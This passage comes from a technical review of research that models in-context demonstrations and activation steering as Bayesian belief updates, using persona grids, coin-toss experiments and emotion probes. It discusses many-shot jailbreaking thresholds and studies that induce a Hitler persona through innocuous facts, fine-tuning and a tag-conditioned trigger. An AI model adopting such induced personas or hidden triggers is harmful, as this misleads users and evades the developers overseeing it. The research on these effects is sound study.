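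The test is still fairly easy in the middle of the range, where the strengths are only 0.1 apart. If the researchers omit 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the fit still includes 0 and 0.4. With a = 1.5, as in the earlier examples, a straight line between those two points would miss a true sigmoid by less than half a percentage point. Only the folds at the two ends of the range require the formula to extrapolate. But a straight line needs measured values on both sides of every gap, whereas the belief-dynamics model describes the whole grid with four numbers, which is better evidence for the formula than its accuracy on omitted strengths.

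### Held-out correlations

Bigelow and colleagues report the correlation between the predicted and measured probabilities. They also report the correlation between predicted and measured crossover points for the three smaller models:

| Experiment | Whole grid | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
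| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Relabeled sentiment, three labels | 0.96 | – |
| High-prior traits | 0.87 | – |

The whole-grid figures for the three smaller models are averages over the personas, so individual personas may have lower values. Qwen's results show that the two scores can differ. Most of the grid lies away from the phase boundary, and a formula can predict those cells well while placing the boundary less accurately.

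Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples. Faster learning puts more of the grid on the plateau, where the probability is already close to 1. For example, a persona that starts at log-odds of −4, with γ = 2 and α = 0.5, would reach even odds at 4 demonstrations. Without steering, its probability would be above 0.95 at 14 of the 25 tested counts. If the same persona reached even odds at 16 demonstrations (γ = 1), its probability would be above 0.95 at only 6. The larger model therefore has fewer informative cells, and its correlation of 0.98 is a weaker test of the formula than the same correlation would be for a model that learns more slowly.

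In the sentiment experiment, the latent concept is a task instead of a persona. The model labels the sentiment of sentences from financial news, but the demonstrations rotate the three labels, so every positive sentence, for example, is labeled "negative". The steering vector is the difference between the activations for the rotated labels and those for the standard ones. The researchers measured the probability of the rotated label. It took many more demonstrations to make this label the most likely answer than it took for the personas.

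The experiment has three labels but only two concepts, the rotated labeling and everything else. Three labels also allow a second rotation, in the opposite direction. A model that had learned only that the usual labels were wrong might split its probability evenly between the two wrong labels for each sentence, and the formula would convert the resulting 0.5 into even odds for the demonstrated rotation. The researchers name the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation.

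The model readily claims high-prior traits, such as openness, before any demonstration or steering. Their correlation of 0.87 is the lowest, but the predictions are not necessarily less accurate, because correlation depends on how much the measured values vary as well as on the size of the errors. If predictions are typically off by 0.07 and the errors are unrelated to the predictions, measured probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.35 give a correlation of 0.98. If the standard deviation is only 0.14, because nearly all the probabilities are high, the same error gives 0.87. The typical error in percentage points would show whether the formula does worse on these traits.

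### How much a high correlation rules out

A crude prediction can also reach a high correlation when the data go from nearly 0 to nearly 1. In the earlier example without steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N. At the 25 demonstration counts in the experiment, a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 16 demonstrations has a correlation of 0.92 with the resulting probability curve, although it is off by 50 percentage points at the crossover. A correlation of 0.98 is clearly better, but the whole range from a bare step to a perfect fit lies between 0.92 and 1.

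Some errors also don't affect correlation. If a model's true curve were always 0.8 times the predicted one, the correlation would be 1, but the prediction would be 20 points too high on the plateau. In the same example, it would put the crossover at 16 demonstrations instead of about 20. Fitting with cross-entropy penalizes such errors, so there is no particular reason to suspect one this large. A calibration plot or an average error would show whether there is one.

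A more serious problem is that rival formulas could score about as well, and the paper does not compare the belief-dynamics model with any. In an earlier example, log-odds of −4 + 1.41·log(1+N) started at the same probability as the square-root curve and crossed at the same point. Over the 25 tested counts, the two curves differ by up to 13 percentage points but still have a correlation of 0.99. A correlation of 0.98 with noisy data therefore cannot show which is right.

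The grid itself could help to separate them. Negative steering delays the crossover, and the length of the delay depends on how the evidence grows. With a = 1.5, the two formulas predict these crossover points:

| Steering strength m | Evidence grows as √N | Evidence grows as log(1+N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| −1 | 30 | 48 |
| −2 | 49 | 141 |
| −3 | 72 | 411 |

At a steering strength of −3, the persona would take over well within 128 demonstrations if evidence grew with their square root, but would not come close to taking over if it grew logarithmically. An experiment without steering would have to measure small differences near the top of the curve to tell these formulas apart. The comparison is less clear when α is a free parameter, because the belief-dynamics model approaches logarithmic growth as α approaches 1. Fitting both formulas to the same 725 averages would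 still show whether one fits better.

The paper does not fit an interaction between m and N either, so it does not test additivity against its most direct alternative. The belief-dynamics model has the form of a logistic regression with m and N^(1−α) as its two predictors. Including their product is routine and would add one parameter, the δ of the previous section.

Crossover points may not reveal an interaction if predictions of them are scored only by correlation. Suppose demonstrations become more effective under positive steering, with δ = 0.25. At five strengths from −1 to 1, the additive formula predicts the crossover points with a correlation of 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 that Bigelow and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B. At a strength of −1, however, it predicts a crossover at 30 demonstrations when the true number is 54. The correlation is high simply because both the predicted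 and true crossover points fall steadily as m rises.

The plateaus, where the probability is close to 0 or 1, are of little use for testing additivity. At log-odds of 4, a steering shift of 1.5 raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.996. If an interaction halved the shift, the probability would be 0.991, which an average over 100 prompts could hardly distinguish from 0.996. With the illustrative parameters and steering strengths from −3 to 3, about 300 of the 725 cells have probabilities within 5 percentage points of 0 or 1. Additivity has to be tested in the remaining cells, preferably by comparing log-odds.

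Even so, four shared parameters could not have reproduced the grids this closely if steering worked only on short prompts, or if demonstrations had no effect under negative steering. The results support approximate additivity in the middle of the range, but the paper does not report how large a departure from additivity would still fit the data.

### Longer prompts and single prompts

The cross-validation folds hold out steering strengths but never demonstration counts, so every fit includes prompts with up to 128 demonstrations. The study therefore does not test whether a formula fitted to short prompts predicts results for long ones. Arora and colleagues made such predictions for demonstrations without steering. A test that includes steering could fit the formula to prompts with up to 32 demonstrations, at all steering strengths, and predict the results for longer prompts.

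That omission matters for many-shot jailbreaking, which the researchers give as an application. A developer would want to know how many examples an attacker needs before the behavior appears. For a well-defended model, that number may be larger than the longest prompt tested, and personas chosen for fast learning do not test that range. The table of crossover points shows that two formulas can differ widely there even when they are nearly identical without steering.

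Bigelow and colleagues say that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. They compare this to findings that people's individual judgments may be poor even when the average across a crowd, or across one person's repeated guesses, is close to optimal. The comparison is reasonable if each prompt produces a noisy version of the same gradual update, but not if each prompt produces a sudden switch at a different number of demonstrations.

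The 100 probabilities behind each average could distinguish the two cases. Near the crossover, most of them would be around 0.5 if the model updates gradually, but about half would be near 0 and half near 1 if it switches suddenly. The final question would have to be the same in every prompt, because some statements are easier to attribute to a psychopath than others, which would also spread the probabilities.

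### Vectors computed from many-shot prompts

In the exploratory experiment on psychopathy in Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, vectors computed after many demonstrations steered the model less than the original vector did at equal length. If demonstrations and steering change the same belief, one might instead expect these vectors to capture the persona especially well and steer the model more.

After the abrupt change at the first demonstration, the vector's length grew slowly in most layers, and its direction moved gradually toward that of the vector computed after 128 demonstrations. Its steering effect recovered slightly but stayed below the original vector's.

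The belief-dynamics model can explain part of it. A steering vector is the difference between activations after the persona's answer and after the opposite answer. Suppose the same N demonstrations of the persona come before both answers, and the final answer counts as one more label. Under the general formula for mixed labels, the two prompts differ in log-odds by 2γ(N+1)^(−α). With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the difference is 2 without demonstrations, 1.4 after one and 0.18 after 128. A contrary answer at the end of a long, consistent prompt hardly changes the belief, so the persona should account for a smaller part of the activation difference as N grows. A vector computed with more demonstrations would therefore steer less when scaled to a fixed length.

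If this explanation were right, the vectors should keep getting weaker, but their effect recovered slightly after the first drop. It also fails to explain why the vectors became longer. The demonstrations may add another difference between the two prompts. Neither answer breaks a pattern until there is at least one demonstration, after which the opposite answer does, and the activations may reflect that break. This would fit a sudden change at the first demonstration, but the researchers did not test it.

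*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests another reason to expect a mismatch. It treats prompting as a form of steering whose strength varies from token to token, whereas ordinary activation steering uses one position or applies the same strength at every position. Its method therefore computes a separate coefficient for each token to try to reproduce the activations that a prompt would cause. If demonstrations work this way, a vector measured at a single answer token would miss much of their effect, no matter how many demonstrations there were.

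The anomaly comes from one model and one persona. It doesn't contradict the formula, which covers only the effect of adding a given vector, not how to compute the vector. But it weakens the case that the vector and the demonstrations act on the same internal representation of the persona.

### Replications and related experiments

The persona questions and the model weights are public, so other researchers could repeat the grid. The paper links to a general library for activation steering but not to code for the experiment or the fits.

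*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, is an outside replication that tests demonstrations without steering. The researchers filled prompts with biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, each harmless in itself, such as a birthplace near the German border. They asked Llama 3.3 70B five questions about its identity, 20 times each, and had another model judge the answers. As the number of facts increased, the share of answers that identified the model as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve, passing 50 percent at about six facts. The paper reports that the belief-dynamics model fitted this curve well.

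This extension is useful because it measures freely written answers instead of the probability of "Yes" or "No". Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern but needed more facts. In GPT-4.1, the share leveled off at around 90 percent, which the formula can't reproduce because it has no ceiling below 100 percent.

Three other datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest this is because such facts do not point to a character the model knows well from pretraining. Their explanation fits the idea that demonstrations select an existing concept, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The formula can fit these datasets only with γ close to zero, much as it fits a model that does not respond to steering by having a set to zero.

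The same researchers combined demonstrations with fine-tuning, which they treat as another shift of the prior. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt as evidence against the persona. After two passes through the training data, the model claimed to be Hitler 71 percent of the time, and the contrary examples recovered 68 percent of the lost score on a separate set of questions about its values. After five passes, it claimed to be Hitler 99 percent of the time, and the examples recovered only 14 percent of the lost score.

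They describe the later persona as crystallized, meaning that its prior has become too concentrated for prompts to move. Simple addition of log-odds could produce much the same pattern. If the contrary examples lowered the log-odds by 3 in both cases, the identity rate would fall from 71 to 11 percent after two passes but only from 99 to 83 percent after five. The prior after five passes would be further from even odds but no more rigid. Deciding between the two explanations requires measuring identity rates with several different numbers of contrary examples and converting those rates to log-odds.

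Two of their other results are harder to reconcile with the formula. In one, the first four to eight contrary examples made the Hitler persona more common in models trained for one or two passes. The researchers think the question-and-answer format cued what the model had learned in training before the content of the answers took effect. The formula counts only the examples' labels, so it can't represent evidence from their format.

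Berczi and colleagues also trained a model to adopt the persona only when a question carried a special tag. Tagged contrary examples lowered the identity rate on tagged questions from 60 percent to 0, while untagged ones raised it to 72 percent. A single set of log-odds cannot move in both directions in response to the same answers, so the model would need separate beliefs for tagged and untagged questions, which is how they interpret the result. They plan to test whether the belief-dynamics model fits a grid of fine-tuning and demonstrations, and have promised to release their code with their full paper.

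Other experiments from 2026 vary both methods, but not in a grid that could test additivity. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* separately analyzes the effects of using up to 16 demonstrations and of changing the steering strength. For broad targets, a few demonstrations brought most of the benefit. Stronger steering expressed the target concept more clearly but eventually made the text less fluent and less faithful to the instructions, so moderate strengths scored best overall. A joint grid that also scored fluency and faithfulness to the instructions could show whether demonstrations make it possible to steer less strongly and preserve the quality of the text.

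*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) also studies personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it estimates the model's belief from its activations. It models the hidden state as a weighted mixture of vectors, one per persona, and treats the weights as the belief. It then tracks the weights as statements by one character are added to the prompt. This method does not assume that the probability of an answer equals the probability of the persona. For psychopathy, it reads the activations at layer 6. A steering vector added at layer 12 cannot affect earlier layers, so an experiment that combined such steering with this method would have to read the activations at layer 12 or later.

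In ordinary text, even the number of demonstrations is not a useful measure of evidence. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and rate from 0 to 10, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The ratings followed the plot. For example, happiness dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered after a rescue. Steering toward an emotion moved the whole sequence of ratings in that direction. The researchers did not try to predict the ratings from the number of sentences, because the amount of evidence varies enormously between texts.

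Additivity could still be tested on such stories. If steering shifts only the prior, the gap in log-odds between the steered and unsteered readings should stay constant throughout the story, however unevenly the evidence arrives. The test would require a measure of belief that converts to log-odds more naturally than a rating out of ten.

The persona grid compares demonstrations and steering by the model's predictions at the time of measurement. Li and colleagues point out that two beliefs that give the same probability may change differently after the next piece of evidence.

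## What new text does to a steered belief

The belief-dynamics model itself predicts that two beliefs with the same probability can respond differently to new text. With the earlier illustrative values (b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 1.5), three states at even odds move apart after ten more demonstrations of the persona:

| State with probability 0.5 | Log-odds after ten more | Probability |
|---|---|---|
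| 16 demonstrations, m = 0 | √26 − 4 = 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 6.25 demonstrations, m = 1 | √16.25 − 2.5 = 1.53 | 0.82 |
| 0 demonstrations, m = 2.67 | √10 = 3.16 | 0.96 |

New demonstrations shift a belief more when more of it comes from steering. This difference is entirely due to the evidence discount, without which all three states would gain the same amount.

An ideal observer choosing between two fixed concepts needs to remember only the current log-odds. Suppose a coin lands heads either 75 percent or 25 percent of the time. Each head adds log 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds of the 75 percent rate, and each tail subtracts the same amount. After eight heads and eight tails, the log-odds are back at their starting value, and the next head has the same effect as it would have had on the first toss.

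If the coin could have any rate of heads, those sixteen tosses do matter. An observer who starts with all rates equally likely and sees k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) of landing heads. This is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises it to 0.60 in the first case but only 0.51 in the second. Li and colleagues call the prediction, 0.5, the content of the belief. The belief's weight is the number of new observations the prediction counts for, which is 2 in the first case and 40 in the second.

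### Measuring weight with coin tosses

To measure weight, Li and colleagues give a model a belief about a coin, append T new tosses, and compare the influence of the old and new information. If h_old is the proportion of heads that the original belief conveys and h_new is the proportion in the new tosses, they fit

prediction = constant + g_old·h_old + g_new·h_new

weight = T × g_old / g_new

For the ideal observer, g_old is n/(n+T+2) and g_new is T/(n+T+2), so the weight equals n, the number of tosses the belief is based on. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes g_old and g_new are 0.78 and 0.20. If a model squeezes all its probabilities toward 0.5, both slopes shrink by the same factor and the weight stays the same.

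The researchers set the model's belief in six ways. Four used only text: a record of tosses written out as H and T, a summary of the counts, a rate of heads reported by a source of stated reliability, and an instruction to assume a certain rate. The other two changed activations, either by adding a steering vector to a short record or by copying activations from the end of a long record into a short one. The researchers read the belief from the probability the model assigned to H as the next toss, or by asking the model for an estimate. In one version they asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and in another for the probability that the next toss would be heads.

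The tests covered nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Even without steering, the models seldom gave earlier tosses the weight that the evidence warranted. They weighted 64 tosses the same as 20 to 53 new ones when the tosses were presented as a record, and the same as 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary, although both forms contain the same information for an ideal observer. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

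The wording of the question mattered too. After a source told Llama-3.1-8B the rate, sixteen new tosses did not change its answer about the next 100 tosses. When the question was about the next toss, the same statement had a weight of 54. A persona experiment that measures the belief with a single question could miss a similar difference.

The relationship between a record's weight and its length also differed between models. Measured from the probability of the next toss, the weight in Qwen3.8-27B was about a third of the record's length at every length from 8 to 64 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weight hardly grew beyond 32 tosses, and in Qwen3-8B it stayed between 3 and 7. If weight grew as N^(1−α), α would be near 0 in Qwen3.8-27B and near 1 in Qwen3-8B. These results give little reason to expect the same form of discount in every model, although weight is not the same quantity as accumulated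 log-odds.

In five of the six models that the researchers ran locally, the same new tosses moved the estimate by different amounts after a record and after a summary, even though the two had given nearly the same estimate. Unequal movement does not always mean unequal weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate moved 1.6 times as far after the summary as after the record, yet the two weights were 22 and 21. The estimate moved less after the record because it was less responsive to all tosses, old and new.

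When three models reasoned in writing before they answered, they usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed a proportion. A record of 64 tosses and a summary of 64 tosses then each carried as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses. When a model miscounted, its answer usually followed the wrong count. These beliefs were firm because of the numbers in the written reasoning, which a model doesn't have when it answers "Yes" or "No" immediately.

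### Adding the vector once

The persona experiments used persistent steering, which adds the vector at every token position. One-shot steering adds it at only a few positions. The network then processes new text without the vector, although the altered activations can still affect later tokens.

Li and colleagues made their vector by subtracting the average activations for coin-toss records with 25 percent heads from those for records with 75 percent heads. They then added or subtracted the vector at the last 4 or 16 positions of a sixteen-toss record. The gap between the two predictions measures the effect of steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gap was 92 to 109 percent of the gap between predictions for real records with 75 and 25 percent heads, so steering changed the current answer about as much as the evidence did.

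They then appended sixteen new tosses and measured retention, the share of the gap that remained. As a control, they replaced the tosses with an equally long passage about a town library. Each range covers different layers and, for the tosses, different numbers of steered positions:

| Model | Real record, after tosses | One-shot steering, after tosses | Real record, after library text | One-shot steering, after library text |
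|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.90 | 1.56 to 1.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 to 1.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.29 | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.60 |

An ideal observer would retain 18/34, or 0.53, of what a sixteen-toss record conveyed. A constant offset in log-odds would retain far more. For example, if adding the vector moved a prediction from 0.5 to 0.75 and subtracting it moved the prediction to 0.25, and new tosses then lowered the unsteered prediction to 0.38, the steered predictions would be 0.65 and 0.17. The gap between them would shrink from 0.50 to 0.48, a retention of 0.96. Retention under one-shot steering in the two 8-billion-parameter models is far from both values.

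In both small models, the library passage left the steered gap intact or widened it, so the effect does not simply fade with distance. The researchers suggest that irrelevant text dilutes the original record without competing with the vector, so the vector has relatively more influence. New tosses do compete with the vector. The models responded to them about as strongly as they did after a real record, so steering had not made the models generally more changeable. They lost what the vector had added and kept updating as usual.

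New tosses did not fully undo the steering in Qwen3-8B. With four steered positions, retention rose from 0.16–0.24 after sixteen tosses to about 0.35 after thirty-two, compared with 0.51 for the real record. An ideal observer's retention can only fall as tosses accumulate, so this model's updating is irregular even without steering.

Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, contrary to a prediction Li and colleagues had fixed in advance. Steering at sixteen positions reproduced the full gap, and 0.40 of it remained after the new tosses, compared with 0.29 when a real record had produced the gap. Steering at four positions produced at most half the gap. The researchers ran the library control only for the four-position versions. In one of these, 0.60 of the gap remained after the library text and 0.61 after the tosses, so the loss may have had nothing to do with evidence.

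Three of every four layers in this model carry forward a running state instead of attending to earlier text. A one-shot change could persist in that state, but the model is also newer and larger than the other two, which could also explain the result. The three remaining local models could not be used to separate these explanations because their next-toss predictions were unsuitable for the test.

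### Trying to steer the weight

If weight were stored along a direction in the activations, an experimenter should be able to increase it by adding that direction. Li and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between records of 64 tosses and records of 8, then added it to the activations for the short records at various strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short record was still worth 2.9 to 4.7 tosses, compared with 4.6 under a control procedure and 17.2 for a real long record. In Qwen3.8-27B, a short record was still worth 1.9 to 3.1 tosses, compared with 21.3 for a real long record.

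Copying the activations at the last one or four positions of a long record into a short one worked no better. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record then had the weight of about 2 tosses, the same as under the control. These results are strong evidence against the particular direction and positions tested, but neither test would have detected a nonlinear code or one spread over all the positions of the record.

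The researchers propose that the models re-estimate the belief each time from the text they attend to, rather than keeping a running count of evidence. A one-shot vector would then supply an answer without any tosses to support it. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything after the record. The activations for the last 16 tosses were still computed with the first 48 visible, so they could have carried a running count. Yet the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34 percent of its former value, and its weight fell to 29 percent, from 14.4 tosses to 4.2.

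This fits the re-reading explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that they did not test for a store of weight separate from the content. It also matters for the persona account, because a model that re-reads its prompt has no single stored log-odds that demonstrations and a vector both adjust. Its answers could still follow the log-odds formula, as long as what it recomputes from the text adds to the vector's effect.

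### Keeping the vector in place

Persistent steering is the right case to compare with the formula. Li and colleagues found that applying a vector at every position in Llama-3.1-8B shifted the log-odds of heads by the same amount no matter how many new tosses followed, as the term a·m predicts. The persona experiments used the same family of models.

The other two models fit less well. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of new tosses, an interaction that additivity rules out. This may be because the experimenter adds the vector at more positions with each new toss. In Qwen3-8B, the vector had no effect on the prediction until new tosses arrived, then shifted it by 1.0 to 2.3 in log-odds. When the vector's sign was reversed, the steered model failed a check on whether it still handled ordinary text normally.

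Persistent steering also weakened the response to new tosses. A constant offset partly explains this. Suppose new tosses put an unsteered prediction at either 0.33 or 0.67, depending on their outcomes. With an offset of 2.3, the same tosses would put it at 0.83 or 0.95, and the slope g_new would fall from 0.67 to about 0.24. In Qwen3-8B, the slope fell to 0.10, so the vector seems to have interfered with the model's use of the evidence as well as shifting its starting point.

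Even a constant offset differs from a change in the prior over the coin's rate, because real evidence gradually outweighs the prior. Suppose an observer has seen eight heads in sixteen tosses and puts the probability of heads at 0.5. Raising that prediction to 0.75 through the prior would take 18 imaginary heads. After 64 more tosses, half of them heads, the prediction would fall to 0.59, and the shift in log-odds would fall from 1.10 to 0.36. A constant offset would keep the prediction at 0.75 however many such tosses followed.

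When a model weighs only two fixed concepts, shifting the prior log-odds is the same as adding a constant offset at every later point. The claim that steering changes the prior depends on this two-concept assumption. In the coin task, persistent steering in Llama-3.1-8B supports the a·m term in the formula but contradicts the description of that term as a prior over the coin's rate.

### What survives of the common account

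The formula of Bigelow and colleagues does not cover the one-shot results, but their grid includes a test of what happens to a persistently steered belief. At a negative steering strength, each demonstration of the persona is evidence against the steering, but the vector's contribution to the log-odds should stay constant as demonstrations accumulate. The formula's good fits at negative strengths support this for persistent steering, at least approximately.

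The coin results limit the broader claim that demonstrations and steering are two ways to change one belief. In two models, a steering vector and a record produced the same next-toss prediction, but sixteen tosses removed nearly all of one effect and less than 60 percent of the other. The two methods therefore produced different beliefs, if a belief includes how the model will respond to evidence.

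In both Qwen models, the vector also changed the model's stated estimate less than real records did. In Qwen3-8B, real records with 75 and 25 percent heads changed the estimate by 0.21, while the two signs of the vector changed it by at most 0.05. In Qwen3.8-27B, the vector changed the estimate by up to 0.18, about half the effect of real records. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the vector nor the real records changed the estimate much, so that comparison is uninformative.

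It is unclear whether beliefs about personas behave like beliefs about coins. A coin's rate can take any value, so two beliefs about it can give the same estimate but have different weights. If a model treats "psychopath or not" as a choice between two fixed answerers, the log-odds fully describe its belief, and a one-shot shift should last. If it also estimates how consistently the character answers, its belief about the persona has a weight too. Neither group tested this, but an experimenter could add the psychopathy vector only at the end of the sixteenth demonstration, append contrary answers without it, and compare the result with an unsteered prompt that starts at the same probability.

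### Belief as a position among emotions

A story gives a reader more than two concepts to weigh. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues build on a cognitive science theory that treats concepts as regions of a space with a few dimensions. For emotions, psychologists have proposed two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). A belief is then a probability distribution over this space, and reading a story moves the belief along a path through the space.

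The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and short synthetic stories, 2,500 to build their measures and 500 to test them. After each sentence, the model rated six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the possible ratings from 0 to 10, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1.

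To check whether the model represents these emotions when it isn't asked about them, the researchers gave it only the story and recorded its activations at the end of each sentence. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to predict the ratings. At layer 9, the typical error was 0.09, a little under one point on the original scale. They also compressed the ratings and the activations into two low-dimensional maps and measured the distances between emotions on each. The distances on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. The distances on the ratings map also had a correlation of 0.93 with distances from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for valence and arousal.

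Six emotions give only fifteen pairwise distances, so these correlations are based on few data points. A control set of six loosely related concepts, including animals and magic, still showed a correlation of 0.71 between ratings and activations. Some of the agreement may therefore come from concepts that happen to occur together in the stories.

Steering toward one emotion also changed the ratings for others. Steering toward sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distance between two emotions on the ratings map predicted the size of these side effects with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.42 for story genres, and distance did not predict side effects for the control set. The p-value for genres, 0.01, is about what a correlation of 0.42 would give with 36 pairs. This suggests that the comparison included each concept's effect on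 itself, at distance zero, which would make distance look more predictive of side effects than it is.

The probes did not work as steering vectors at a single layer, because the effect of adding a probe's weights disappeared after a few layers, before it reached the output. Steering across seven layers at once prevented this. A difference-of-means vector worked at one layer and had smaller side effects, but its largest effect on the target emotion was also smaller. An experimenter may therefore be able to read a belief from a direction that does not control it.

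The researchers steered the model again for each reading, so their experiment does not show whether an emotion added once would survive the next sentence. Averaging the ratings also hides some of the belief, since an average of 5 can come from a model that is sure of 5 or from one divided between 0 and 10. Neither pattern directly shows the belief's weight. One could measure that by finding two stories with the same six ratings, adding the same sentence to both, and comparing how far the ratings move.

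### Replacing the single log-odds

For personas that exclude one another, extending the belief-dynamics model beyond two concepts is straightforward. Give each persona i its own prior term bᵢ, its own response to the steering vector aᵢ, and a log-likelihood Eᵢ from the text:

p(cᵢ|x) ∝ exp(bᵢ + aᵢ·m + Eᵢ)

The log-odds between any two personas are still a sum of three differences. With K personas, K − 1 such log-odds determine all the probabilities. The emotion ratings instead need a separate distribution for each dimension, because a story can be both sad and frightening.

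An invented example with three personas shows what lumping the alternatives together conceals. The assistant has b = 0 and a = 0, the psychopath b = −4 and a = 1.5, and the narcissist b = −3 and a = 1.2. The vector is meant for the psychopath, but the narcissist is a close neighbor:

| Steering strength m | Assistant | Psychopath | Narcissist | Log-odds of psychopath against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
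| 0 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −4.05 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 | −1.44 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The psychopath's log-odds against the assistant alone rise by 3 at each step. Its log-odds against all the alternatives combined rise by 2.6 and then 1.5, because the narcissist becomes the main alternative. The narcissist is also more probable than the psychopath at m = 2. The binary formula cannot represent either effect, although it could still fit the last column well over a small enough range of strengths.

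Later demonstrations can also add less when two personas are similar. Suppose each demonstration favors the psychopath over the assistant by 2.25 in log-odds but over the narcissist by only 0.3, since the two would give many of the same answers. Without steering, the first demonstration adds 2.0 to the psychopath's log-odds against the rest and the second adds 1.3. From the fifth onward, each adds about 0.3. This slowdown comes from the narcissist, since every demonstration counts in full, with no evidence discount. If similar personas contribute to the fitted discount, α should be larger for personas with many close neighbors than for isolated ones.

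## Other explanations of the same curves

Bayesian inference predicts an S-shaped learning curve, but many other processes also produce one, and non-Bayesian formulas fit many-shot curves about as well. Stronger evidence would come from testing for properties that Bayes' rule requires but a good fit does not guarantee. Researchers have tested several of these, mostly with coin tosses and other simple data for which they can calculate the ideal prediction exactly.

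### Learning from self-generated data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the martingale property. This property applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian learner that treats the tosses as exchangeable must give every future toss the same probability of heads. If the learner generates the next toss itself and adds it to the record, its prediction may go up or down but must stay the same on average, because the generated toss contains no new information.

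An observer who starts with all rates of heads equally likely and sees one head gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads. A generated head, which has a probability of 2/3, would raise this to 3/4, and a generated tail would lower it to 1/2. The average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as before, as Bayesian updating requires. A model that went to 0.85 after a generated head and to 1/2 after a generated tail would average 0.73, so its own generated tosses would, on average, make it more confident of heads.

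Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT models up to GPT-4, all now several generations old. They gave each model 50 tosses and had it generate more. With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100, violations were more frequent. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and diseases. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

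Falck and colleagues acknowledge that failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. A model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step will go wrong at least once in 22 percent of 25-toss sequences but 63 percent of 100-toss ones. The test also assumes exchangeability. An observer who suspects that the coin may change could follow Bayes' rule and still fail the test, because they may give a later toss different odds from the next one.

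The belief-dynamics model fails this test too, so a language model that followed its formula exactly would not be Bayesian by this standard. With b = −4 and γ = 1, the formula gives the persona's answer a probability of 1.8 percent before any demonstrations. If the language model generated that answer itself, the probability would rise to 4.7 percent, and if it generated the opposite answer, the probability would fall to 0.7 percent. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average 0.7 percent instead of the required 1.8. The gap comes from the mismatch noted earlier between how the formula weighs answers and how it predicts them.

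Another of their measurements supports an evidence discount. As the number of tosses grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank at a slower rate than an ideal learner's. Counting every toss as the same fraction of a toss would increase the uncertainty but not change the rate at which it shrinks, so the slower rate suggests that later tosses counted for less than earlier ones.

### Coin flips and forgetting

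In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions directly with Bayesian ones and reached a more favorable conclusion. They tested small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B. All initially favored heads, and those without instruction tuning usually gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, even when the prompt stated a different rate. Showing the models example tosses worked better than stating the rate. Three tosses improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

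To test how the models update, the researchers gave them 100 tosses of a coin whose rate of heads changed from 75 to 25 percent halfway through. A Bayesian observer who assumed the coin never changed would count all tosses equally. The models adapted faster than that, so the researchers added a decay factor, which multiplies the old counts of heads and tails before adding each new toss, with a factor of 1 meaning no forgetting.

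The fitted factors ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. A decay factor of λ limits the total weight of the remembered tosses to that of 1/(1−λ) tosses, so these models behaved as if they remembered between 1.4 and 11 tosses. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but it is large at the lower values. They also report that instruction tuning generally lowers the factor, but it did so in only two of the three pairs they list. In the third, Mistral 7B, the factor rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

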